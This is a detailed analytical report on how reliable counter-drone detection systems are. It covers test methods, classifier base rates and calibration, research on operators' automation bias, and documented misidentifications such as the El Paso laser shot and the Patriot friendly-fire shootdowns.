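A system earned 50 points for detecting the drone, 50 for placing it within 100 m, and smaller amounts for showing details such as its speed, altitude and model and the pilot's position. It lost 3 points for each false alarm, so a system that detected the drone but raised 16 false alarms would still be 2 points ahead, counting only detection and false alarms. That seems far too lenient for an airport, where one false alarm can stop traffic. INTERPOL itself says that a false alarm may be comparable to a real drone.

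INTERPOL declared no winner, and 61 tests across 17 systems, fewer than four each on average, were hardly enough to pick one. A system with four detections in four tests could still have a true detection rate as low as 47 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent bound).

INTERPOL found that systems that listened for radio signals were better at detecting drones from popular manufacturers, because their libraries contained those signals. All the drones were unmodified commercial models. The suppliers' own trained staff operated the equipment, whereas at a real airport the operator would probably be a police officer or a member of the security team. Some suppliers could not install their systems in the nine hours allowed. INTERPOL blames this mainly on the suppliers' eagerness and "a large amount of unjustified optimism".

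The trial is also five years old, which is a long time in this market, and INTERPOL warns against using its results to predict later performance.

### The COURAGEOUS method

INTERPOL was also a partner in COURAGEOUS, a European Union project to give police forces a common way of testing these systems. According to INTERPOL's *Project Courageous*, the Belgian Royal Military Academy coordinated the project, which included police and research partners from several countries. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) describes the method, which starts from ten scenarios: a prison, an airport, a nuclear plant, a government building, a stadium, an outdoor concert, a political rally, an international summit, a land border and a maritime border.

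For each scenario, the testers fly drones that carry satellite-positioning loggers. The system under test records its tracks in a common file format, and the testers compare these with the logged flight paths. They measure results in seconds. Time counts as a true positive when the system correctly tracks and identifies a drone, a false positive when it mistakes something else for a drone and tracks it, and a false negative when it misses a drone.

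Suppose a drone flies for 600 seconds, and the system tracks it for 540 seconds but also tracks a gull as a drone for 60. Precision is the share of reported drone time that was correct, which here is 540 of the 600 seconds reported, or 90 per cent. The system also tracked the drone for 90 per cent of its flight.

Counting seconds is fair to a system that briefly loses a track, but it hides the number of separate false alarms, which operators care about. One gull followed for a minute scores the same as 60 gulls followed for a second each, even though the 60 gulls produce 60 false alarms instead of one. A buyer would therefore want a count of separate alarms too.

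The method converts each measurement to a score between 0 and 1, and the user sets the weight of each score. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for detection and 0.5 for identification, while system B scores 0.7 and 0.8. A prison that gives detection 80 per cent of the weight would choose A, by 0.82 to 0.72. A stadium with many authorised camera drones might give identification 60 per cent and choose B, by 0.76 to 0.66. Letting users set the weights is sensible, but readers can learn little from a total score unless the weights are reported with it.

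The project held trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain. The Belgian trial ran from 2 to 5 October 2023 at a barracks in Lombardsijde, according to Savage (2023), and used the maritime border scenario. Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber (2024) explain in *COURAGEOUS* that the organisers did not rank the systems, because the purpose was to test the evaluation method. Across the trials, pilots flew both commercial and home-built drones. Most flights followed planned routes, but police units also flew freely, without telling the system operators what to expect.

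CEN, the European standards committee, published the test method in October 2024 as *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), which is expressly not an official standard. The document concentrates on detection, tracking and identification and largely leaves out stopping the drone, according to CEN-CENELEC's *New CWA for monitoring the misuse of drones* (2024). The performance data remain closed because they concern systems that protect critical infrastructure.

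That secrecy is reasonable, because a list of what a particular system misses would help an attacker. The project planned to share results among the relevant authorities, but a stadium owner or an independent researcher still can't check whether a product's test results in Belgium support the claims in its brochure.

### Why vendors' figures are hard to compare

Geert De Cubber, who works on robotics at the Belgian academy, told Savage that several companies claimed to detect 90 or 95 per cent of drones. Without a standard test, he said, "these performance claims are worthless". That is a little harsh, because a figure can still be informative if it comes with a full account of the test, but a percentage alone leaves out most of what a buyer needs.

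A system's detection rate depends on whether the test counts flights or seconds. If a system watches ten flights of 100 seconds each and tracks the drone for only the last 50 seconds of each, its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it detects 100 per cent of drones, while a tester who counts seconds would report 50 per cent. If each flight began 2 km away, the 50 seconds missed might be all the time the crew had to decide.

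The range, the type of drone and what else was in the air matter just as much. A manufacturer can raise the detection rate by making the system more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms, so a detection rate means very little without a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate also needs a unit, because "two per cent" could refer to video frames, tracks or alerts, and two per cent of frames may be hundreds of errors an hour.

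Products also differ in what they can sense. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* examined 144 products and found that 64 per cent monitored radio signals, 55 per cent used radar and 47 per cent had ordinary cameras. More than half relied on a single detection technology. If a radio detector scores 99 per cent on transmitting drones and a radar scores 90 per cent on all drones, the scores are not directly comparable because the tests covered different sets of drones.

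### The same classifier in two skies

Suppose a buyer has trustworthy figures for a classifier's sensitivity and specificity. A sensitivity of 95 per cent means it raises an alert for 95 of every 100 real threats, and a specificity of 98 per cent means it raises no alert for 98 of every 100 harmless tracks. The buyer still doesn't know how often an alert will be right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are threats.

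| | Peacetime base | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Real threats | 2 | 60 |
| True alerts (95 per cent of threats) | 1.9 | 57 |
| False alarms (2 per cent of harmless tracks) | About 20 | 0.8 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9 per cent | 99 per cent |

With the same software, about ten out of every eleven alerts are false at the peacetime base, while almost every alert is real on the front line. A unit that learned to trust the alerts in combat could be wrong most of the time if it kept trusting them at the base.

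Drones tend to be common in test datasets, as they are at the front line. In the radio test from *DroneShield-AI*, 82 per cent of the samples contained a drone, and 99 per cent of the detector's alerts were correct. The detector gave false alarms on 14 of the 384 samples without a drone, or 3.6 per cent. At the same error rates, 1,000 tracks that included only two drones would produce about 36 false alarms, and only 5 per cent of alerts would be correct. Precision figures from the COURAGEOUS trials have the same limitation, because organisers who book a site for a few days naturally keep drones in the air for much of the time.

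To make half of the peacetime alerts real, the specificity would have to rise from 98 to about 99.8 per cent. Adding a second sensor can help more than modestly improving the first. If the second sensor checks every alert with the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 82 per cent of the alerts that pass both will be real. Independence is difficult to achieve because a gull that resembles a drone on radar may also resemble one on camera when it covers only six pixels. If the second sensor accepts half of the first one's false alarms, only 15 per cent of the remaining alerts will be real.

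The calculation is also too favourable because it assumes that the classifier recognises threats, when it actually recognises drones. Suppose the 1,000 tracks include 50 hobby and delivery drones as well as the two attackers. A perfect drone classifier would correctly raise 52 drone alerts, but only two of them, or 4 per cent, would concern a threat.

COURAGEOUS reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe and attributed 10 per cent to terrorists, 25 per cent to other criminals and 55 per cent to people who often broke the rules without necessarily meaning harm. Somebody had found each of these flights worrying enough to report, so the share of dangerous flights among all drone flights is presumably much lower.

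### When 97 per cent stops meaning 97 per cent

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 97 in 100 of the tracks it labels "quadcopter, 97 per cent" should be quadcopters. An accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. On TRIDENT, the evidential system with plain averaging got 97.2 per cent of segments right, but its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points. Most of that gap must have been underconfidence, because the system was nearly always right. An operator who relied on its confidence figures would have hesitated over many correct answers.

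Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a classifier's confidence. Engineers divide the raw scores by one fixed number, chosen on a separate set of examples so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. For the conventional system in the Amsterdam study, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 15 points to 6. But scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it can't make confidence any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The conventional system's confidence was no better than chance at this before or after scaling.

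A classifier can also lose its calibration when it is moved to a new site. Suppose engineers calibrate it on a test set in which half the objects are quadcopters. A 97 per cent quadcopter label then means odds of 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. At a base where only 1 track in 100 is a quadcopter, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying 32 by 1/99 gives odds of roughly 1 to 3, so the chance that the track is a quadcopter is about 25 per cent, although the software has no fault and still displays 97.

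Engineers can correct for this if they know the local base rate. Changes in the sensor data are harder to deal with. One conventional system in the Amsterdam study was supposed to learn how much weight to give video, sound and radio. Video was sufficient in training, so the system learned to rely on video alone. It classified every clean test segment correctly, but its accuracy fell to 61 per cent with noise on the video, even though the radio data were still clean.

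A change of site can cause a similar drop in accuracy. In simulation, the intent classifier in *DroneShield-AI* fell to 69 per cent accuracy when the layout of the defended site changed. A version whose inputs did not depend on the site's scale stayed at about 90 per cent. When several conditions changed together, that version was 60 to 62 per cent accurate, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

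INTERPOL concluded from the Oslo tests that buyers should test a system where they intend to use it. Most testing took place in very open areas away from the eventual site, and the results often did not match performance in real use. INTERPOL also recommends regular retesting, since a new building within range can reduce what the system detects.

A base could do much of this before connecting any effector. It could run the system for several weeks, have people check each alert against camera recordings, and fly its own drones at unannounced times to measure what the system misses. The periods between flights would be just as valuable because they would show how often harmless tracks cause false alarms. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of them do, the base would need about 1,500 harmless tracks in a row, including tracks of local gulls, without a false alarm.

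## What studies of operators show

Even a classifier that has passed tests at its own site will sometimes label a gull as a drone. Asking a person to authorise each engagement helps only if that person can catch such mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy justifies, for example by approving a shot at the gull because the screen shows "drone". Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's correct advice, for example by dismissing an attacking drone as another false alarm.

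Very few experiments on counter-drone operators have been published. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as recognising aircraft or approving strikes, and from US Army research on Patriot missile crews.

### Identifying aircraft with AI or human advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

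Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, describing it as well tested raised switching by only 1.7 percentage points, and a harder round raised it by 3.5. Skill mattered more. People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

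These switching rates are a poor measure of automation bias. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that is right about half the time.

Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. A counter-drone operator usually sees the software's label first, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view.

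### Cadets compared with the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

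| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9 per cent | 9.0 per cent |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of rounds in which the AI was wrong, adjusted estimate) | 8 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Did not switch to right AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4 per cent | 45.1 per cent |

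The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate the risk because the advice was correct in about half of the rounds they cover. The adjusted estimates are more useful for judging a safeguard. At the peacetime base rate described earlier, 1,000 tracks produce about 20 false alarms and two real threats. If the adjusted estimates held at that rate, the cadets would approve one or two engagements against harmless objects, and the public three or four.

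Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as widespread algorithm aversion, but it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers count 229 of those (89 per cent) as rejections. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice rounds right without help, so they are very unlikely to have disagreed with a correct AI that often.

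The difference in automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the role of AI training, since knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the public sample came from nine countries.

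### Soldiers who discount the machine

Other studies of military personnel have found no automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes experiments in which he and two colleagues asked people to approve or reject strikes. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The experiments used 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). But refusing a strike is usually the cautious choice, while refusing to stop an attacking drone may get people killed.

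Australian researchers tested decisions closer to those of a gun crew. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed officer cadets 12 video clips each and asked them to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The clips showed a person holding a weapon or a harmless object, with a correct label, an incorrect label or no label on the screen. The labels did not significantly affect whether the cadets decided correctly, either among the 54 who saw clear video or among the 27 who saw blurred video.

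In one set of clear clips, the cadets had an estimated 94 per cent chance of deciding correctly when a person in uniform held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the same person held an oddly shaped camera. They trusted their own eyes enough to shoot at people holding cameras, and correct labels did not reliably stop them. However, the blurred condition had only 27 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

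Motivation may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews experiments on AI explanations, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own jobs.

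### How alerts, time pressure and training change reliance

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), 68 people monitored simulated drones with an imperfect collision warning. They were less likely to act on an alarm (compliance) when the system was prone to false alarms, and less likely to trust the system when it was silent (reliance) if it was prone to misses.

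Crews are therefore more likely to ignore a real alert at a quiet base where ten out of eleven alerts are false, and more likely to approve a rare false one on a front line where nearly every alert is real. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that supports the front-line prediction, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. People have little reason to become complacent with an adviser that is right only half the time, like the one in the aircraft experiments.

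In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues found that a fairly accurate aid made people faster and more often right at identifying which of six simulated ships was behaving in a hostile way. But Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports that people doing an air traffic control task made more errors when the aid was wrong than when they had no aid.

Time pressure tends to make people rely more on automation. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) cites an experiment in which hurried participants relied on it more overall. Horowitz and Kahn's results can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because their harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

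A second crew member does not necessarily keep a crew from following wrong automated cues. Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* describes flight crews who received such cues. They took the wrong action more often than crews with a paper checklist, and they talked to each other less before acting.

In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate amount of AI background were the most likely to switch their answer on AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. The estimate for those with the most background is based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

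Practice at the specific task looks more promising. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) tested 40 French military aircrew in a virtual cockpit. While flying low over terrain, they had 10 seconds to check whether an accompanying drone's target proposal correctly described the target's position. Half of the proposals were wrong, and at first the aircrew misjudged about half of them, which is no better than chance.

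Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes on 160 practice trials with feedback. The next day their error rate had fallen from 48 to 25 per cent, while the untrained group's had fallen from 51 to 43. The trained group also answered faster, in 6.0 seconds instead of 7.5. This is a large gain for such short training, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted beyond a day, and a 25 per cent error rate is still high for a safeguard.

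### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explanations can reduce algorithm aversion. In the Israeli experiments, when participants received more detailed information, they were as willing to approve a strike on an AI's advice as on a human analyst's. That is an improvement if the AI deserves as much trust as the analyst, but the finding does not show whether the approvals were right.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured both in a study of network security, *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. They asked 57 people to review 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drone networks. Participants did not have to identify aircraft, and they were reviewing past events rather than responding to an approaching drone. The AI was right on 14 alerts. One group saw only its verdict, another could consult a dashboard of explanations, and a third could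 question a chatbot.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 74 per cent | 86 per cent | 89 per cent |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57 per cent | 29 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Decided correctly | 62 per cent | 74 per cent | 71 per cent |

Explanations improved overall accuracy but made people much worse at catching the AI's errors. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 70 per cent, so the chatbot group's review added almost nothing. The middle row matters most for a person whose job is to stop a wrong engagement.

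The researchers deliberately included confident wrong verdicts and hesitant right ones, so their results can't show whether accurate confidence figures would help. In the West Point experiment, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, but that adviser was right no more often than the other one. The cadets were responding to an assurance, as an operator does when a screen shows "97 per cent" at a site where the true figure is far lower.

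Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026) provide the most direct evidence on counter-drone work in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, drawing on COURAGEOUS and other trials. They observed that false alarms tire operators and make them worse at telling drones from harmless objects. Operators understood simple confidence badges more easily than numbers hidden in a menu. When the software gave a short reason for changing a label, operators were better at judging its reliability and second-guessed it less. These are informed observations, without error rates or a comparison group. Second-guessing the software less helps only when the new label is right, as the chatbot results suggest.

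### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A wrong answer in these experiments could not kill anyone, and most participants were members of the public or trainee officers at a screen. Real danger might make operators more careful, or more afraid of letting an attacker through. The US Army's use of Patriot, a highly automated defence against missiles and aircraft, is the most fully studied case of people supervising such a weapon in war.

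During the invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches shot down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. They hit a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. On 25 March, a Patriot radar also illuminated a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar without injuring anyone, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

Hawley (2008), in *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment*, puts the friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements. That is based on only 11 launches, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The 18 per cent figure also excludes friendly aircraft that crews correctly did not engage.

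Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootdowns partly to failures in automated tracking and in the equipment used to distinguish friend from foe. Established practice also favoured the automatic settings. An Army briefing in July 2003 also identified a weakness in training, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The officers controlling the launchers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had declined. This focus on ballistic missiles helps explain why the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success", as SpaceNews reported.

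In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air-defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among Patriot crews, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. John Hawley, a psychologist at the laboratory with 35 years' experience of Patriot, placed more weight on preparation. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the procedure requires. He also warned of a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation, where crews do too little of the work to stay good at it but must take over when the machine fails.

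Hawley's diagnosis seems more useful than Vane's, because telling people to be vigilant does not teach them to recognise a wrong track. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco later addressed training in that skill in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006).

Counter-drone crews work under different conditions from Patriot crews. Patriot crews seldom had to decide whether to launch, while a counter-drone crew may face false alarms every day, so it is more likely to become numb to alerts than to be surprised by one. A counter-drone operator can often see the target through a camera, which a Patriot crew could not. A missing transponder reply should worry a Patriot crew but is normal for a small drone. A wrong decision usually destroys a machine instead of killing a pilot, which may make people quicker to approve an engagement. Many of the people deciding,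 such as local police officers after their two-week course, will have far less training than a Patriot officer.

Counter-drone crews face almost the same training problem. A crew that practises only against attack drones will get good at stopping them but may stop asking what else a track could be. Exercises should therefore include police quadcopters, delivery drones and gulls, some with wrong labels, and feedback after each decision on whether it was right. The French results suggest that even short practice of this kind could help, but it still needs testing on counter-drone crews.

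## What recorded misidentifications show

After a real engagement, outsiders have to work out what the object was, what the crew saw and who approved the shot, often from officials' conflicting accounts, whereas researchers running an experiment already know whose aircraft is on the screen. The public cases still usually give some idea of what went wrong. The crew may have mistaken the type of object (classification) or its owner (identification), or one organisation may not have told another what it was about to fly or fire (coordination).

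### Harmless objects taken for hostile drones

In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a high-energy laser, on loan from the Pentagon, near Fort Bliss, an Army base next to the airport in El Paso, Texas. Late on 10 February the FAA closed the airspace over the city up to 18,000 feet, saying the closure would last ten days. Medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The FAA reopened the airspace after about eight hours, under pressure from the White House, according to Demirjian in *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace*.

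Two accounts of the shot soon circulated. The administration gave one in a post by Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and a statement to reporters. Unnamed officials gave the other to NPR (*El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology*, 2026), ABC News (*FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon laser*, 2026) and The Intercept (2026).

| Question | The administration | Unnamed officials |
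|---|---|---|
| What was in the air? | Drones from Mexican cartels | A foil party balloon, according to NPR's source; one of The Intercept's sources said a cartel drone may have been damaged or disabled |
| Who fired? | The Department of War | CBP, with the Pentagon's permission |
| Why did the airspace close? | Cartel drones had crossed the border | The FAA was worried about what the laser could do to aircraft |

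The balloon account is more likely. Several news organisations heard it from people close to the events, and Demirjian stated it as fact two months later. The administration offered no evidence for its own version. Still, the leaks came during a dispute between the FAA and the Pentagon, so some of the sources had an interest in how the story was reported. Nobody has published a picture of the target.

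Other reports do not fit either version neatly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that CBP hit nothing, while The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that it reportedly took down four suspected cartel drones. These may be different shots. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees aviation, wrote in March that officials had used the laser near the border "on multiple occasions". In a passage quoted by Unmanned Airspace (2026), she added that this did not appear to have stopped any specific drone threat. Cantwell is a political opponent of the administration, but she wrote after a classified briefing on the incidents, so her account is the best on-the-record support for the balloon version.

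If the target was a balloon, the error was in classification. A camera, a radio sensor or a comparison with the local wind might have raised doubts. A foil balloon's metal coating can return a strong radar echo, which makes a crew more likely to notice the balloon. Nobody has disclosed which sensors the CBP crew used, how long they watched or whether an AI classifier had labelled the object.

The crew also had reason to expect a drone. A Homeland Security official told Congress in 2025 that sensors detected about 148 drones a day within 500 metres of the southern border, ABC News reported. Averaged over the border's length of about 3,100 km, that is only one drone a day for every 21 km. But drones cluster around smuggling routes, and El Paso may see far more than the average. The crew would have needed a local figure, and a rough count of the balloons that drift over a city of nearly 700,000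 people.

The authority for the shot is also in dispute. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had agreed to let CBP use the laser, but who approved this shot is not public. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told a Senate hearing that coordination had gone on for 14 months and that section 130i did not require the FAA's approval. Senator Tammy Duckworth replied in a letter (Senator Duckworth's office, 2026) that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace beforehand.

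They could both be right, since section 130i requires coordination but does not explicitly give the FAA a veto. It is odder that Ditlevson's defence relies on section 130i, which empowers the military's own personnel. If CBP agents fired, the natural authority would be the separate power of their parent department, Homeland Security, which has a similar duty to coordinate with the FAA. Duffy said he did not think communication was the problem, but the head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, who works under him, told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

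### Friendly drones taken for hostile ones

About two weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, some 50 miles south-east of El Paso. In a joint statement to CNN, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA confirmed an engagement, called the drone "seemingly threatening", and said that it was in military airspace and that no commercial aircraft were nearby (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

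Reports disagree on when the US military shot down a Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas. The Los Angeles Times gives the date as Thursday 26 February, but CBS News' *Pentagon shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas* gives it as the day before. Wednesday is more likely, because sources told Insurance Journal (2026) that the military notified the FAA that day, after firing. The same sources said the military had not realised whose drone it was.

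The soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone, as a perfect classifier would have, but they were wrong about its owner. The information that would have corrected them was at CBP, which had not told the military task force on the border that it planned to fly there, according to DefenseScoop's *After back-to-back airspace blunders earlier this year, border task force shoots down*. An unannounced drone in military airspace fails procedural identification, whoever owns it.

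The drone's behaviour may not have helped to identify it either, since a border agency's drone and a smuggler's scout both have reason to hover over the same crossing points and watch the same patrols. The agencies have not explained what seemed threatening. Their joint statement refers only to "counter-unmanned aircraft system authorities" without naming the law, which for soldiers would presumably be section 130i. It is not publicly known whether an AI classifier was involved.

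CBP lost a drone to the shot, and the FAA widened an existing flight restriction around the town. The restriction was to last until 24 June, and air ambulances could fly there only by arrangement with the task force.

Officials then tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) reports that the laser shuts off automatically when it detects the position signal that airliners broadcast, even while it is tracking a suspected drone. It did so when a distant plane bound for Albuquerque came within about one degree of its line of sight, and the testers did not at first know why. To see what the beam could do to an airliner, they also fired at a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage for up to eight seconds from the laser's maximum effective range, and reported no structural damage. In April the FAA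 concluded that the military's systems posed no increased risk to the flying public.

These findings about airliners are useful but have little bearing on the mistakes made in February. A party balloon broadcasts no signal, so the shut-off would not have protected it. The shut-off could have protected the CBP drone only if the drone was broadcasting the signal that triggers it, which no public account mentions. The direct remedy for Fort Hancock is for CBP to send the soldiers its flight schedule and for the soldiers to check it.

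No inspector general appears to have published findings on either shot. On 13 March, Duckworth asked three inspectors general for a joint investigation, noting that the administration had called the incidents classified. In June, New Mexico congressman Gabe Vasquez was still trying to make the Pentagon produce a report, according to Lopez's *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (2026). The DoD Office of Inspector General is evaluating how well the military's counter-drone systems work together, but its *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation* (2026) mentions neither El Paso nor Fort Hancock.

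The German frigate Hessen made a similar mistake with a much larger aircraft. On 26 February 2024, while protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea under a defensive European Union mandate, it fired two missiles at an unidentified drone. Both missiles malfunctioned and fell into the sea. The drone was an American MQ-9 Reaper, which has a wingspan of about 20 m. According to the German defence ministry, the ship had asked its allies whether the drone was theirs, and none of them claimed it. The Reaper reportedly belonged to a separate US counter-terrorism mission. The sensor picture and the ship's detailed rules of engagement are not public, nor is whether an AI classifier played any role.

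The Hessen's crew had taken proper care. How strongly silence suggests that a drone is hostile depends on how likely a friendly owner is to answer. If a crew initially puts the chance that a drone is friendly at 20 per cent and hostile at 80 per cent, and friendly owners answer nine times in ten, silence cuts the chance that it is friendly to about 2 per cent. If they answer only half the time, because some belong to a mission outside the network, the chance is still about 11 per cent. A crew that doesn't know which missions its question has reached cannot tell which answer rate applies.

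Ukraine has probably lost far more friendly drones than any of these places, though there is no reliable public count. Drone pilots there often describe losing aircraft to their own side's jammers. A jammer disrupts every drone that uses the affected frequencies, so these losses can occur without anyone misidentifying a friendly drone. Local commanders can reduce the losses by agreeing on times and frequencies, but that is difficult when more than a thousand Russian reconnaissance drones may cross the front in a day.

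A pilot who loses a drone's video link seldom learns whether the cause was Russian jamming, Ukrainian jamming or a loose antenna. Troops who shoot at every drone, as those in northern Israel did, can see what they hit if they recover the wreck. Neither jamming nor shooting at every drone depends on an AI classifier, and public accounts of individual losses rarely specify whether one was running.

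### Hostile drones missed or recognised too late

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border. It killed three American soldiers and injured more than 40 others. In the following days, US officials gave reporters two explanations. One was that the defenders had mistaken the attack drone for an American drone returning at about the same time. The other was that they had never detected it, possibly because it flew so low.

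The explanations differ on where the error occurred. If the defenders saw the drone and took it for their own, they misidentified a hostile drone as friendly, the reverse of the error at Fort Hancock. If no sensor detected it, nobody had a track to identify. The US military's rules would have allowed force in self-defence in either case, so a lack of authority does not explain the outcome. Neither explanation mentions an AI classifier.

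The returning drone shows a weakness in procedural identification. Suppose a base expects one friendly drone from the north-east at 05:30, and two tracks arrive from that direction within a minute of each other. Each fits the schedule when checked alone. The software or the crew has to use the schedule to clear only one aircraft, so at least one track remains unknown. That check works only if the sensors show two separate tracks, and a low-flying attacker may not appear until it is very close.

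The record is much fuller for the rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, where Thomas Crooks shot at Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Before the attack Crooks flew a drone for more than eight minutes. The Secret Service never detected it, because its counter-drone system was out of order. FedScoop's *Subpar Secret Service drone defense flagged in Trump assassination attempt report* sets out what the inspector general of Homeland Security found:

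- One inexperienced operator was running the system alone, after the Secret Service had denied one request for a second operator and left another unanswered.
- He had received an informal training session of 20 minutes, which did not cover malfunctions.
- He did not test the equipment the day before, as agency policy required.
- The manufacturer had few support staff at the weekend, so the repair took hours.
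- The fault was a broken Ethernet cable.

Any classifier in the system was irrelevant because no data reached it. Software probably would not have labelled the drone a threat anyway, since a young man's quadcopter near a rally looks like a hobbyist's. The Secret Service lost the chance to locate the pilot. An officer who walked over and asked Crooks what he was doing might have learned more than they could have from any threat score.

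### Ordinary aircraft taken for drones

In late 2024 people in New Jersey and neighbouring states reported seeing thousands of drones at night. Within a few weeks the FBI received more than 5,000 tips, of which about 100 were worth following up. In mid-December the FBI, the FAA, Homeland Security and the Pentagon concluded that people had seen lawful commercial, hobby and police drones, crewed aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. The FAA still banned drone flights over parts of the state for about a month. In January 2025 the White House said that the FAA had authorised many of the drones, for research and other purposes.

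Most witnesses judged lights by eye, so an AI classifier played no known part in their reports. It is easy to mistake an airliner for a drone at night because the eye cannot measure the distance to a light in a dark sky. An airliner 5 km away, flying across the line of sight at 75 m/s, moves through the same angle each second as a drone 1 km away flying at 15 m/s. An airliner flying straight towards the witness hardly seems to move, so it can look like a hovering drone. A single camera has the same problem unless a radar or rangefinder supplies the distance.

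No one fired at these lights, and officials had weeks to sort out the reports. A base crew with 18 seconds might have had to decide whether to fire while a bright light still seemed to hover over the fence. News coverage probably also added to the false reports, because it led people to go outside to look for drones, and they saw the usual evening air traffic.

### Classification, identification and coordination

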